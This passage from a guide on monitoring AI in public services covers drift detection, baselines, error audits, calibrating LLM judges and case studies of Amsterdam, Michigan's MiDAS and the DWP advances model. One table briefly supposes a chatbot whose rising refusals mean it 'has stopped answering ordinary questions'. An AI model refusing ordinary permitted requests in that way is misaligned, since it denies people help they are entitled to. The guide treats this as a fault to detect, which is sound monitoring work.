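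These problems mostly make a system look better than it is, but a pilot can also make it look worse. Staff are slow with any new tool in the first few weeks, and a fault like Amsterdam's low threshold might take only an afternoon to correct. Correcting it changes the system, though, so the team needs fresh cases to show that the correction worked.

### What people in a trial are owed

People choose to use GOV.UK Chat. The app's opening screens carry a warning that AI can make mistakes, advice to check answers against the source, and an explanation of how the app uses conversations. Government helplines remain open, according to the press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026). People who applied for welfare in Amsterdam in the summer of 2023 had no comparable choice, because they needed the money and the model screened every application.

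When people cannot refuse to take part in a trial, their representatives should have a say before it starts. Amsterdam began consulting its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, in the autumn of 2021. The city dropped age and some other variables in response to the council's comments. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told its elected councillors only in the month it planned to begin.

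An advisory committee does not need a veto. The project manager doubted that this committee would ever have agreed, and the city's own analysis showed that the existing process was also unfair. But elected councillors could have weighed those arguments in public if they had heard them in 2022. If a city overrules the people it is about to test a system on, it should at least publish its reasons and put the question to a vote.

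Preparation cannot remove all the risk. The researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really determine discrimination once it has happened. If so, some people in a trial will be harmed, and everyone else will learn from it. The team owes the people in the trial a comparison group and enough cases to answer the trial's question, since otherwise they take the risk for nothing. It also owes them a stopping rule written down before it sees any results.

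Finally, the public body should put right any harm the trial does. In Amsterdam, this would have meant explaining to people whom the model had wrongly flagged why investigators had contacted them. In the letter office, a version with a recall of 81% would miss about ten urgent letters during the month at 5%. Staff would find these letters in the ordinary queue, and a caseworker could telephone all the writers in a day to ask whether the delay had harmed them.

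## Baselines, drift detection and alarms

After full release, the invented letter-sorting office no longer has a project team reading the logs every morning, but it still has to notice if the service gets worse. It needs a record of how the system behaved when it worked well, and a rule for how far that behaviour may change before someone investigates.

### What to monitor

The NIST report AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories. The last column shows what each might mean in the letter office.

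| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of letters marked urgent each day |
| Operations | Does the infrastructure give a steady service? | Hours between scanning a letter and sorting it |
| Human factors | Do people understand the output and find it good? | How often caseworkers remove a mark |
| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | Letters with stock phrases meant to trigger a mark |
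| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether the public record describes the version in use |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it do people good more widely? | Waiting times for everyone whose letter gets no mark |

The team drafted the categories from an initial 23 papers and revised them after workshops with federal staff and about 200 outside experts. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so researchers may be neglecting a subject that practitioners worry about. The report collects opinions and published findings and does not test any monitoring method.

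Participants complained that there were no accepted standards for monitoring, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". They also described missing baselines, correct answers that arrive late or never, and logs scattered across separate systems. The letter office could easily have scattered logs, because the scanner, the text-conversion software and the model may each keep their own. Unless all three use the same reference number for a letter, nobody can trace why it went unmarked. The missing plan is easier to fix, because the office can write down who receives an alert and what that person checks first before switching the alert on.

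### Recording a baseline

A baseline is the recorded inputs, outputs and error rates of a system in normal operation. To tell whether 1,500 marked letters next March is unusual, the office needs to know that the model marked about 1,200 a month at launch.

Chakraborty divides assurance into four "pillars": checks before deployment, activation, response during live operation, and learning shared between departments. During activation, the department records the mix of inputs, the first performance figures and the known edge cases as its baseline. It also sets alert thresholds and agrees who will watch the system and how often. The project team then signs the system over to the team that will run it.

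In Chakraborty's comparison of four frameworks, only the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses this step, by requiring providers to include a monitoring plan in their technical documents. Chakraborty worked alone, has not tested the scheme, and runs a company that builds tools for activation and live monitoring. The case for a baseline does not depend on that comparison, though, because without a baseline the office has nothing to measure later figures against.

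It is less obvious which data to use as the baseline. Chakraborty's description of activation refers to inputs from before launch, but the worked example uses the first weeks of live operation. The UK testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, suggests comparing recent inputs with the training data. In the letter office, the developers may have trained the model on a set with extra urgent letters, so ordinary post would look like a large change on the first day. The first eight weeks of live service are a better choice, provided caseworkers check a sample of the marks during those weeks, since otherwise the office might record a fault as normal.

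The office should then keep the baseline fixed. Suppose handwritten letters rise by half a percentage point a month, from 15% of the post to 27% after two years. If the office compares each month only with the one before, it will never see a change of more than half a point. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests that keep adding new data to the comparison sample, since the changed data make later data look less unusual. The office should set a new baseline only after checking that the system still works well, and it should keep the old one.

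### Two kinds of drift

Drift can be a change in the inputs, often called data drift, or a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The rise in handwritten letters is data drift. The office can detect it by counting those letters, without knowing which ones were urgent.

In the second kind, often called concept drift, the right answer for the same letter changes. Suppose Parliament shortens the time claimants have to send a missing form before their payments stop. Each month, 200 letters about missing forms that used to be routine are now urgent. They look the same as before, and the model leaves all of them unmarked. It still finds 812 urgent letters, but there are now 1,200 to find, so its recall falls from 81% to 68%.

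Counting inputs cannot reveal this, so the office has to check whether the marks are correct, as described in "Measuring errors in live decisions". Public bodies can know about many of these changes in advance, because they come from new rules with a known start date. A policy official who tells the service owner about each change a month ahead could prevent more harm than a sophisticated detector.

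### The population stability index

A common measure of data drift is the population stability index, which lenders use to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people in the data behind a credit score. For each category, the analyst subtracts the old share from the new one, multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and adds up the results:

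PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose that at launch 70% of the office's letters were forms and documents, 20% reported changes such as a new address, and 10% were about something else. The shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%. The three categories contribute 0.0154, 0.0112 and 0.0203, so the index is 0.047.

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 means a small change, and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces these thresholds to Lewis, a writer on credit scoring. The office's index is below 0.1, so an alert set at that level would not go off even though the share of "something else" had grown by half.

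Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that the customary thresholds have no statistical justification, because they ignore the number of cases. A better test multiplies the index by nm ÷ (n + m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods, and compares the result with a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution. For three categories and a 5% false alarm rate, the cut-off is 5.99. With 20,000 letters in each period, the office's result is about 470, so the change is almost certainly not due to chance. With 100 letters in each period, the result would be 2.3, which could easily be due to chance.

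With this much post, even trivial changes exceed the test's cut-off. If one letter in 100 moved from the first category to the third, the index would be only 0.0011, but the test result would be 11, well above the cut-off. The office should therefore use the test to rule out chance, and judge separately whether the change could be large enough to matter to claimants.

Small batches cause the opposite problem, false alarms. With ten categories and a large baseline, chance alone gives an average index of about 9 divided by the batch size, or 0.18 for 50 cases. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a dataset about people's incomes, with ten categories for each variable and an alarm line of 0.2. Although nothing had changed, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on none with batches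 of 300. The letter office receives about 950 letters a day, so it could use the index daily for all its post, but not for a group that sends 50 letters a day.

Rare categories can also distort the index. If the office starts to receive letters about a benefit that did not exist at launch, that category's original share is zero and the index is infinite. A category that was tiny at launch can dominate the total and cause false alarms, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns. Analysts can merge small categories or, as Ba recommends in such cases, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure with an upper limit.

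### When the index misleads

When the rule on missing forms changes, the model misses 388 urgent letters a month instead of 188, but the index stays at zero because the mix of letters is the same.

A drift index that tracks each variable separately can stay at zero even when the inputs change. Suppose handwritten letters remain at 15% of the post and letters about hardship at 5%, but people in hardship, who used to type, now mostly write by hand. The index for each share stays at zero, although the model now receives more handwritten letters about hardship, which were rare before. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) therefore pairs the index with a measure of how much the correlations between variables have changed.

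A large shift may also be harmless. If the department asks claimants to confirm their addresses and 10,000 printed slips come back in a month, the index jumps to 0.33. The model leaves the slips unmarked, as it should, and finds as many urgent letters as before. The extra reading may lengthen the queue, in which case the department needs more staff rather than a different model.

Some researchers therefore test only for harmful shifts, which *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines as shifts that worsen performance too much. Such a test is closer to what a public body needs to know, but it requires someone to establish at least some correct answers, whereas the stability index needs only counts. The office could use the index each day to decide when to look more closely, and base any major decision on checked letters.

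### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have used control charts for about a century to tell ordinary variation from a real change. The letter office could make one for the number of letters the model marks each day:

1. Count the marked letters on every working day of the baseline period and take the average, here 57.
2. Calculate the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily counts vary around the average. Suppose it is 8.
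3. Draw limits three standard deviations above and below the average, at 81 and 33.
4. Plot each new day's count and investigate any that falls outside the limits.

If the counts follow a bell curve and nothing has changed, a count will fall outside the limits by chance about once in 370 working days, or roughly every 18 months, which few offices would mind. But the chart tests each day's count separately, so it is slow to reveal a small, lasting rise. If the average rose from 57 to 65, about 44 working days would pass before a count crossed a limit. During that time, staff who can read only 60 marked letters a day would fall five letters further behind every day.

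A cumulative sum detects such a rise sooner because it adds up small excesses. The office chooses the rise it wants to catch, here 8 letters a day, and adds half of it to the baseline average, which gives 61. Each day it subtracts 61 from the count and adds the difference to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the office resets it to zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes five standard deviations, or 40.

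| Day | Letters marked | Difference from 61 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 70 | +9 | 12 |
| 3 | 59 | −2 | 10 |
| 4 | 73 | +12 | 22 |
| 5 | 68 | +7 | 29 |
| 6 | 71 | +10 | 39 |
| 7 | 66 | +5 | 44 (alarm) |

Every count in the table is well inside the limits of the ordinary chart. On average, the cumulative sum takes about 10 working days to detect a rise of 8 letters, compared with 44 for the chart. The office can run a second cumulative sum to detect falls, which might mean that the model has started to miss urgent letters. With both running, the office can expect a false alarm about every 465 working days.

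These figures assume that one day's count does not affect the next and that all days are alike. If the weekend's post arrives on Mondays, the office should compare Mondays only with other Mondays or use weekly totals. Researchers have already applied cumulative sums to the inputs and performance of clinical AI, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of a monitoring service for hospitals.

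### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the office runs an independent test every month, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If it tested ten signals every working day, it could expect about 125 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop opening them.

When tests follow a fixed schedule, *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) limits false alarms by dividing the total permitted error rate by the number of planned tests. With 12 monthly tests and a total rate of 5%, each test is allowed an error rate of 0.42%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%. The stricter tests need stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so they miss more small changes.

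Managers who check a dashboard whenever they like need a sequential test, because its false alarm rate holds however often they look. One way to build such a test is to place an imaginary bet that something has changed.

The office starts with a stake of £1. At baseline, the model marks 6% of letters, and the office wants to detect a rise to 8%. For every marked letter, it multiplies the stake by 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33. For every unmarked letter, it multiplies the stake by 92 ÷ 94, or 0.979. As long as the true share is 6%, the gains and losses balance on average, so the bet is fair. A fair bet has at most a 5% chance of ever turning £1 into £20, so if the office sounds the alarm at £20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if someone checks after every letter. If the share is 8% from the start, the stake will typically reach £20 after about a day's post.

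However, the stake shrinks while nothing changes, and after a quiet month almost none of it would be left. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) solves this by spreading the stake over many possible starting times. The office could put £1/2 on a bet that starts on day 1, £1/6 on day 2, £1/12 on day 3, and so on, with the total never exceeding £1. A bet that starts on day 21 has a stake of only £1/462 and must grow 9,240-fold to reach £20, so detecting the same rise takes about three days instead of one.

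For the letter office, the cumulative sum is probably enough, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's afternoon only about once every two years. A sequential test is worth the extra effort where an alarm stops a service automatically. But the 5% limit applies only if normal operation stays at the baseline. If the share of marked letters rises to 7% every winter, the test will eventually raise an alarm even though nothing is wrong.

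### How detectors perform

Farran compared this kind of sequential test with seven common detectors on artificial data. The detectors ran at their default settings over 2,500 observations in which nothing changed. Four of the seven raised a false alarm in more than 90% of runs. One of these was Page-Hinkley, a relative of the cumulative sum, which raised one in 99.6% of runs. The sequential test raised one in 3.8% of runs.

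Another detector, ADWIN, did better still, with false alarms in 0.9% of runs. It was also faster, detecting an abrupt change after 27 observations, compared with 77 for the sequential test. When the change began in a small part of the data and spread, ADWIN needed 115 observations and the sequential test 1,919. Farran objects that nothing guarantees ADWIN's low false-alarm rate over a longer run. The sequential test also needs the correct answer for every case, which the letter office would have only if caseworkers recorded whether each letter was urgent. The safest lesson for a public body is to test any detector on a few months of its own stable data before relying on the default settings.

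Evidence on how to handle many signals at once is weaker. Ba simulated 20 variables, five of which had changed, and reports that about one alarm in four was false without a correction. But 15 stable variables tested at the 5% level would produce an average of 0.75 false alarms alongside five real ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be false. Singh concludes that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms substantially, but the detailed results show the same number with and without them. More tests do bring more false alarms, but neither set of figures is a good basis for setting thresholds.

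False alarms do more damage when a system reacts to them automatically. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026), each alarm reset the model, and having many false alarms worsened performance in nearly all the cases tested. An alarm in a public service should therefore lead to an investigation first. The section "Pausing, rolling back and correcting a live system" covers what may follow.

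Field evidence comes mostly from healthcare, and it shows that drift happens but not that detectors catch it. The review *From model failure to system harm* reports that a model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration produced more false positives over time, and that staff accept fewer alerts as the number of alerts grows. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, but it warns that decline is not inevitable and that models should be retrained only after the cause has been found.

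Someone also has to be responsible for monitoring drift. Interviewees in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* commonly reported drift, and the title refers to the lack of clear responsibility for watching for it. Manufacturers of medical devices must already monitor them by law, and NHS guidance tells the organisations that adopt the devices to watch for drift as well. The letter office has no existing division of responsibility like this, so it has to write one into its contract.

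### Signals from chatbots and agents

An office can count features of a chatbot's answers even though they don't fall into classes such as "marked" and "unmarked". An agent, a system that takes actions such as looking up records, gives the office more to count. Suppose the office adds an assistant that answers claimants' questions and can look up the progress of a claim.

| Signal that rises | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
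|---|---|---|
| Refusals | More people ask about other departments' services | The model has stopped answering ordinary questions |
| Length of answers | Questions have become more complex | Answers bury the main point |
| Look-ups per question | More people ask about several claims | The agent repeats a failed search |
| Cost per question | Use has moved to harder cases | The agent is stuck in a loop, or the supplier has changed the model |

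A fall in one of these signals can matter as much as a rise. Fewer refusals, for example, may mean that the assistant has become more helpful or that it now answers questions it should pass to a caseworker. None of the signals shows whether an answer is right, so when one changes, someone should read some of the conversations.

The office can also sort the questions by topic and apply the stability index. In one of Ba's worked examples, a system receives 3,000 prompts a week in five categories, and balance enquiries rise from 25% to 40% of the total. Across all five categories, the index is 0.20. This counts as a small change under the customary bands, but with 3,000 prompts it cannot be due to chance.

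The office should record an agent's actions as well as its words. An agent may open six other claimants' files to produce a polite and accurate reply, and the reply alone would not show this. Complete records of long tasks are expensive, and several workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. The office could save money by logging every action that changes a record or opens personal data, and only a sample of the rest.

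### The privacy cost of logs

A letter to a benefits office may describe an illness, a debt or a violent partner. Each copy in a monitoring log lets more people read the letter and adds another place from which it can leak. Removing names may not be enough to hide who wrote it. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents which found that the time and details of an activity could identify a user even if the user's identifier revealed nothing.

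Deleting too much data also does harm. It left South Wales Police unable to compare error rates between groups. A benefits office that kept only the letters its model marked could never find out whom the model had missed.

Most of the methods above need very little personal information. For the stability index and the control charts, the office can keep daily counts of letters by type, by whether they were handwritten and by whether the model marked them. It can store these counts for years, though it should merge very small groups, since a count of one letter from a particular village might identify the writer. To trace individual faults, it also needs to record each letter's reference number, the model's version and the score, but not the text. It could delete these records after a year.

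Monitoring also creates records about staff. Britain's medicines regulator worked with Newton's Tree, whose Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) dashboard tracks input data, outputs and how healthcare staff use a product. Such monitoring could detect clinicians who rely too much on AI because of fatigue or time pressure, according to the MedRegs blog post *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). In the letter office, a very low rate of removed marks could be a sign of the same over-reliance. But if managers use the log to rank individuals, caseworkers may start removing marks to look careful, and the rate will no longer show whether they check. The office can avoid this by reporting the rate for whole teams.

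Counts and scores cannot show why the model missed a letter, so the office also needs the full text of some letters. It could keep a random sample of a few hundred a month, including unmarked ones, in a store that only two or three named people can open. It could also record each time they open it.

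## Measuring errors in live decisions

Daily counts can show that the letter-sorting office's model marks more letters than it used to, but not whether the marks are right. To check this, the office needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each letter, established independently of the model. Caseworkers supply it before a test, but in live service it often arrives late, and for many cases it never does.

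When a claimant writes that her landlord has threatened to evict her, it may take weeks to learn whether she really was about to lose her home. If staff read the letter at once and help with the rent, she is not evicted, and her file later looks like that of someone who was never at risk. The file looks the same if the letter waits and she borrows the money from her sister.

### Selective labels and feedback loops

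This problem is harder for fraud teams because investigators mainly check the claims that a model flags. The resulting data have selective labels, meaning that the correct answer is known only for the cases that somebody chose to check.

A hypothetical fraud model flags 500 of 10,000 claims. Investigators find that 150 of the 500 are fraudulent, so 30% of the flags are correct. The model has found 75% of all fraud if the other 9,500 claims include 50 frauds, but 23% if they include 500. The team's records would be the same in both cases.

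Selective labels can also distort the next version of the model. Suppose two towns each submit 10,000 claims a year, of which 2% are fraudulent. Out of habit, investigators check 600 random claims from the first town and 400 from the second, and find 12 frauds and 8. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as honest, the new model will rate the first town's claims as 50% riskier. If the team then divides its checks in proportion to the frauds it found, the first town gets 600 checks again and the false difference persists. If the team sends all its checks to the town that looks worse, it stops collecting data that could correct the mistake. This is a feedback loop, like the one in the EHRC's example of police photographs.

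Dividing the number of frauds found by the number of checks would give 2% for both towns. This works only because the investigators picked claims at random. When a model picks the claims, the results may not hold for the rest. Rao and colleagues list feedback loops between people and AI as a notable challenge in monitoring. The main remedy is to check some cases that the system did not choose.

### Auditing the letters the model passed over

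Each month, the invented office draws 400 letters at random from the 18,800 that the model left unmarked, and experienced caseworkers reread them. They find 4 urgent ones, or 1%, so the best estimate is that the model missed 188. This estimate is imprecise because the sample contains so few urgent letters. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27% to 2.54%, or about 50 to 480 missed letters a month. Since the model correctly marked 812 urgent letters, its recall could be anywhere from 63% to 94%.

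That interval comes from an exact method. Its lower end is the miss rate at which an audit would find four or more urgent letters only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which an audit would find four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The simpler margin-of-error formula would give a range of 5 to 371 letters, but the upper end of that range is too low.

With 4,000 letters and 40 urgent ones, the range would narrow to between about 135 and 255. At a minute each, 4,000 letters would take 67 hours, compared with less than seven for 400. The office could reach 4,000 letters by combining ten monthly audits, as long as neither the model nor the post had changed much in that time.

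An audit is useful even though staff in this office eventually read every letter. Staff could tick a box whenever an unmarked letter turned out to be urgent, and those ticks are worth having. But a caseworker who opens a letter from the ordinary queue expects it to be routine and is thinking about the claim, so they may not notice that it is urgent. The audit shows how many urgent letters staff fail to tick. If the auditors read each day's sample of about 19 letters on the day it arrives, the few people whose urgent letters they find also get help sooner.

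The office can make a more precise estimate from the same 400 letters by stratified sampling, which means dividing the letters into groups (strata) and sampling each group separately. Suppose 1,800 unmarked letters scored just below the model's threshold and include 150 of the 188 missed urgent letters, while the other 17,000 include 38. The office samples 200 letters from each stratum. It then counts each urgent letter found in the first stratum 9 times (1,800 ÷ 200) and each one found in the second 85 times (17,000 ÷ 200). The typical margin of error falls from about 183 letters to 131. A simple random sample would need about 780 letters to be as precise.

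Rereading only the near misses would be a mistake. If the text-conversion software garbles a letter, any worrying words may be lost, and the model may give the letter a very low score. An audit of 200 low-scoring letters will often find none that are urgent, but as many as 250 of the 17,000 could still be urgent. The office can also treat handwritten letters, or letters from a group it has reason to worry about, as separate strata.

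The rereaders should not know what the model decided. The simplest way to arrange this is to mix marked letters into the pile. Each letter also needs a second, independent reader, as in the tests before launch. If a single reader wrongly calls 1% of routine letters urgent, that adds about four false finds to the four real ones and doubles the estimate to 376 missed letters.

According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the DWP already uses random samples to estimate fraud and error in benefits, and 91% of its benefit spending in 2025–26 was subject to this sampling. The samples reveal mistakes that few people would report, including an estimated £1.1 billion that officials overpaid and £1.2 billion that they underpaid.

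Even with careful sampling, people can disagree about what counts as an error and who made it. When a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, the DWP sometimes records this as a claimant error even though its own files show the income. The head of the National Audit Office has objected to this since 2018–19 and would classify it as an official error. The letter office should define "urgent" in writing, with examples, before the first audit. Otherwise, its miss rate may change because a new reader has a different idea of urgency.

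### Language models as judges

Reading a chatbot's answers is slow, so an office may want a second language model to mark them. This model can mark every answer overnight, but it makes mistakes too. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

Calibrating a judge means measuring its mistakes against human readers and correcting for them. Suppose the invented office's assistant gives 5,000 answers a month, and the judge fails 300 and passes 4,700. Caseworkers who have not seen the judge's verdicts read a random 150 from each set. They find 75 wrong answers among the failed ones and 3 among the passed ones. Scaled to the full sets, these counts become 150 and 94, or 244 wrong answers in all. The true error rate is therefore about 4.9%, compared with the 6% of answers the judge failed.

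The two rates are close only because the judge's two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. It wrongly failed 150 answers and passed an estimated 94 wrong ones, which is more than a third of all the wrong answers. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on 3 wrong answers found in a sample of 150, a result consistent with anything from about 20 to 270 wrong answers among the 4,700 that the judge passed. Caseworkers should therefore spend most of their time on answers that the judge passed.

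Suppliers may prefer to report how often a judge agrees with people. In this example the judge and the caseworkers agree on 95.1% of answers, which sounds excellent. A judge that passed everything would agree with them exactly as often. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, separates the two:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two markers would agree if each kept their overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. Here it is 89.7%, so the real judge scores about 0.53. The judge that passes everything scores zero.

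A judge may also favour answers for the wrong reasons, such as length or a confident tone. The office can test for this by adding polite filler to some correct and incorrect answers and checking whether the verdicts change. If the judge and the assistant come from the same supplier, they may make the same mistakes about benefit rules, so the office should give the judge the official guidance. The office has to recalibrate the judge whenever either model changes. It should also do so when claimants start asking about something new, since a judge that is reliable on opening hours may be poor on disability rules.

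### Appeals, complaints, overrides and outcomes

Public bodies already hold records that look like measurements of error. They cost little to collect, and each is biased in its own way.

Appeal figures can misstate the error rate because they depend on who appeals. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims and 2,000 of the refusals are wrong. If 5% of the wrongly refused and 1% of the rightly refused appeal, there will be 180 appeals, of which 100 will succeed if the tribunal is always right. The office could report that appeals overturned 1% of its refusals, and a campaigner could report that 56% of appeals succeeded, but the true error rate is 20%. People who are ill, afraid of officials or unable to read the decision letter are probably less likely to appeal, so errors in their cases are the most likely to be missing from the figures.

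Complaints have the same bias. In the letter office they have a second one, because letter writers do not know about the model and will complain only about the delay. Nobody will count the letter as a miss unless staff look up how the model scored it.

Staff overrides show only the errors that staff noticed. In the example month, 388 of the model's 1,200 marks are wrong. If caseworkers remove 100 of them and the office assumes that the rest are right, it will calculate a precision of 92% when the real figure is 68%. The office can estimate how many wrong marks staff miss by planting old routine letters, with the names changed, that carry a wrong mark. If staff remove only a quarter of these marks, 100 removals in the real caseload suggest about 400 wrong marks. The office should tell staff that it does this and use the results only for the team as a whole.

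Later outcomes, such as an emergency payment or an eviction, are closer to what the office cares about, but they have many other causes, and good service prevents some of them. The office could learn something by counting evictions among people whose letters went unmarked, but it could not calculate a miss rate from that count.

These records are better for finding faults than for estimating error rates. One successful appeal may reveal a fault that affects thousands of people who never appealed, so someone should investigate what went wrong in each successful appeal and which other cases the same fault could have affected.

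### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. The system made some fraud findings on its own, while staff had some involvement in others. After criticism from members of Congress and others, the agency reviewed the cases.

| Type of case | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
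|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

The first row comes from a union newspaper's account, Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The second comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

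The famous 93% error rate holds only for cases that the program decided by itself, although the headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) applied it to the state's fraud findings in general. About 28,000 other cases had some staff involvement. If the agency went on to reverse those at the rate it had found by May 2017, the error rate for the whole system would be about 68%. That is still disastrous, but it is far enough below 93% that an office should not extend an error rate from the cases it reviewed first to all the rest.

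Nearly half of the findings with staff involvement were also reversed on review. In 72% of these reversals, the agency's stated reason was that it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives about $462 for every week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. A second reader applying the same rule would have made the same error, so blind rereading can catch slips and differences of opinion but not a bad rule that every reader follows.

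Some of the remaining errors came from missing information. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5%, the relevant information had arrived after the decision and was on file. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes a data-import fault that often led to accusations based on incomplete information.

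The review measured how many fraud findings had enough evidence behind them, which is the right question when the state is imposing a penalty. A reversal does not prove that the person was honest, because the agency reversed the wage-averaging cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. The review covered only people whom MiDAS had accused, so it could not show how much fraud the system missed.

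A state audit in February 2016 found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A second audit that April found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusation, so they could not appeal in time. Counting that year's appeals would therefore have made the system look better than it was.

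### The Universal Credit advances model

People who need money before their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance. The DWP uses a model to score these requests for fraud risk. Staff review the high-risk ones and approve or refuse them.

The department uses two of the safeguards described above. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the tool's public record, staff are not shown a risk rating or told that the model made the referral. They also receive a control group of requests, which includes a random sample that the model rated low-risk. Without these safeguards, training the model on the outcomes of past requests, as the department did, could create a feedback loop.

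DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment* (2025) reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample between April 2024 and March 2025. It describes the sample as high-risk and low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". If this means half of each, the ratio could hardly exceed 2, because half of the sample would have the same fraud rate as the requests the model refers. DWP may have drawn the same fraction of each group, or reweighted the results, but the assessment does not explain which. It also does not estimate how much fraud the model misses, although the low-risk sample is partly meant to monitor this.

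The department used two ratios to compare groups. The first is how likely a group's requests were to be referred, relative to a comparison group. The second is how likely a referral was to be correct.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
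| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were much less likely to be correct. The department accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for older groups and decided to retrain it. The oldest group had a very high ratio of 49, but it made only 0.1% of the requests, and few people of that age can claim Universal Credit.

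Referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct as referrals of single people, yet the model referred couples just 17% less often. If referrals followed the risk of fraud, the model would have referred far fewer couples. The department called this outcome "good" because both ratios are below 1, but a test that compares only the direction of the two ratios can miss many needless checks.

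The DWP counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refused the advance, so a wrongful refusal counts in the model's favour. This affects the result for non-UK nationals, whose requests the model referred more than twice as often as those of UK nationals. Referrals of the two groups were about equally likely to end in refusal, which may mean that the model's referrals reflected real differences in fraud. The department points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so these figures don't show that any group commits more fraud. The same figures would also appear if staff refused genuine requests from non-UK nationals more readily. A second reader could test this by reviewing a sample of files with the nationality removed. Even if every refusal was right, non-UK nationals still faced checks that ended in approval at more than twice the rate of UK nationals.

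The department says its checks delay an approved advance by a median of one day. Half of the people could have waited longer, and someone who asks for an advance may have no money for food.

The largest gap in the analysis is that age was the only one of the nine legally protected characteristics it covered. The department uses answers to its equality questions only when at least 70% of people have responded, and the response rate among people the model referred was lower. There are therefore no results for race, sex or disability. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier analysis, which the Public Law Project obtained under freedom of information law, found disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to the 2025 assessment, reported illness and couple claims cannot be used as substitutes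 for disability and marriage.

The 70% rule is a reasonable guard against misleading results, since people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But it also means the department can keep running the model for years without learning how it affects most protected groups. A voluntary survey of a few thousand referred and unreferred claimants, with reminders and an assurance that answers would not affect their claims, might provide some of the missing data.

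Outside checks have not filled this gap. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that the department satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, partly with classified information that the IMA cannot publish. That does not settle the question raised by the referral rates, because a model can make more errors for some nationalities even if nationality is not a factor. Amsterdam also left nationality out of Smart Check, and the model still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often.

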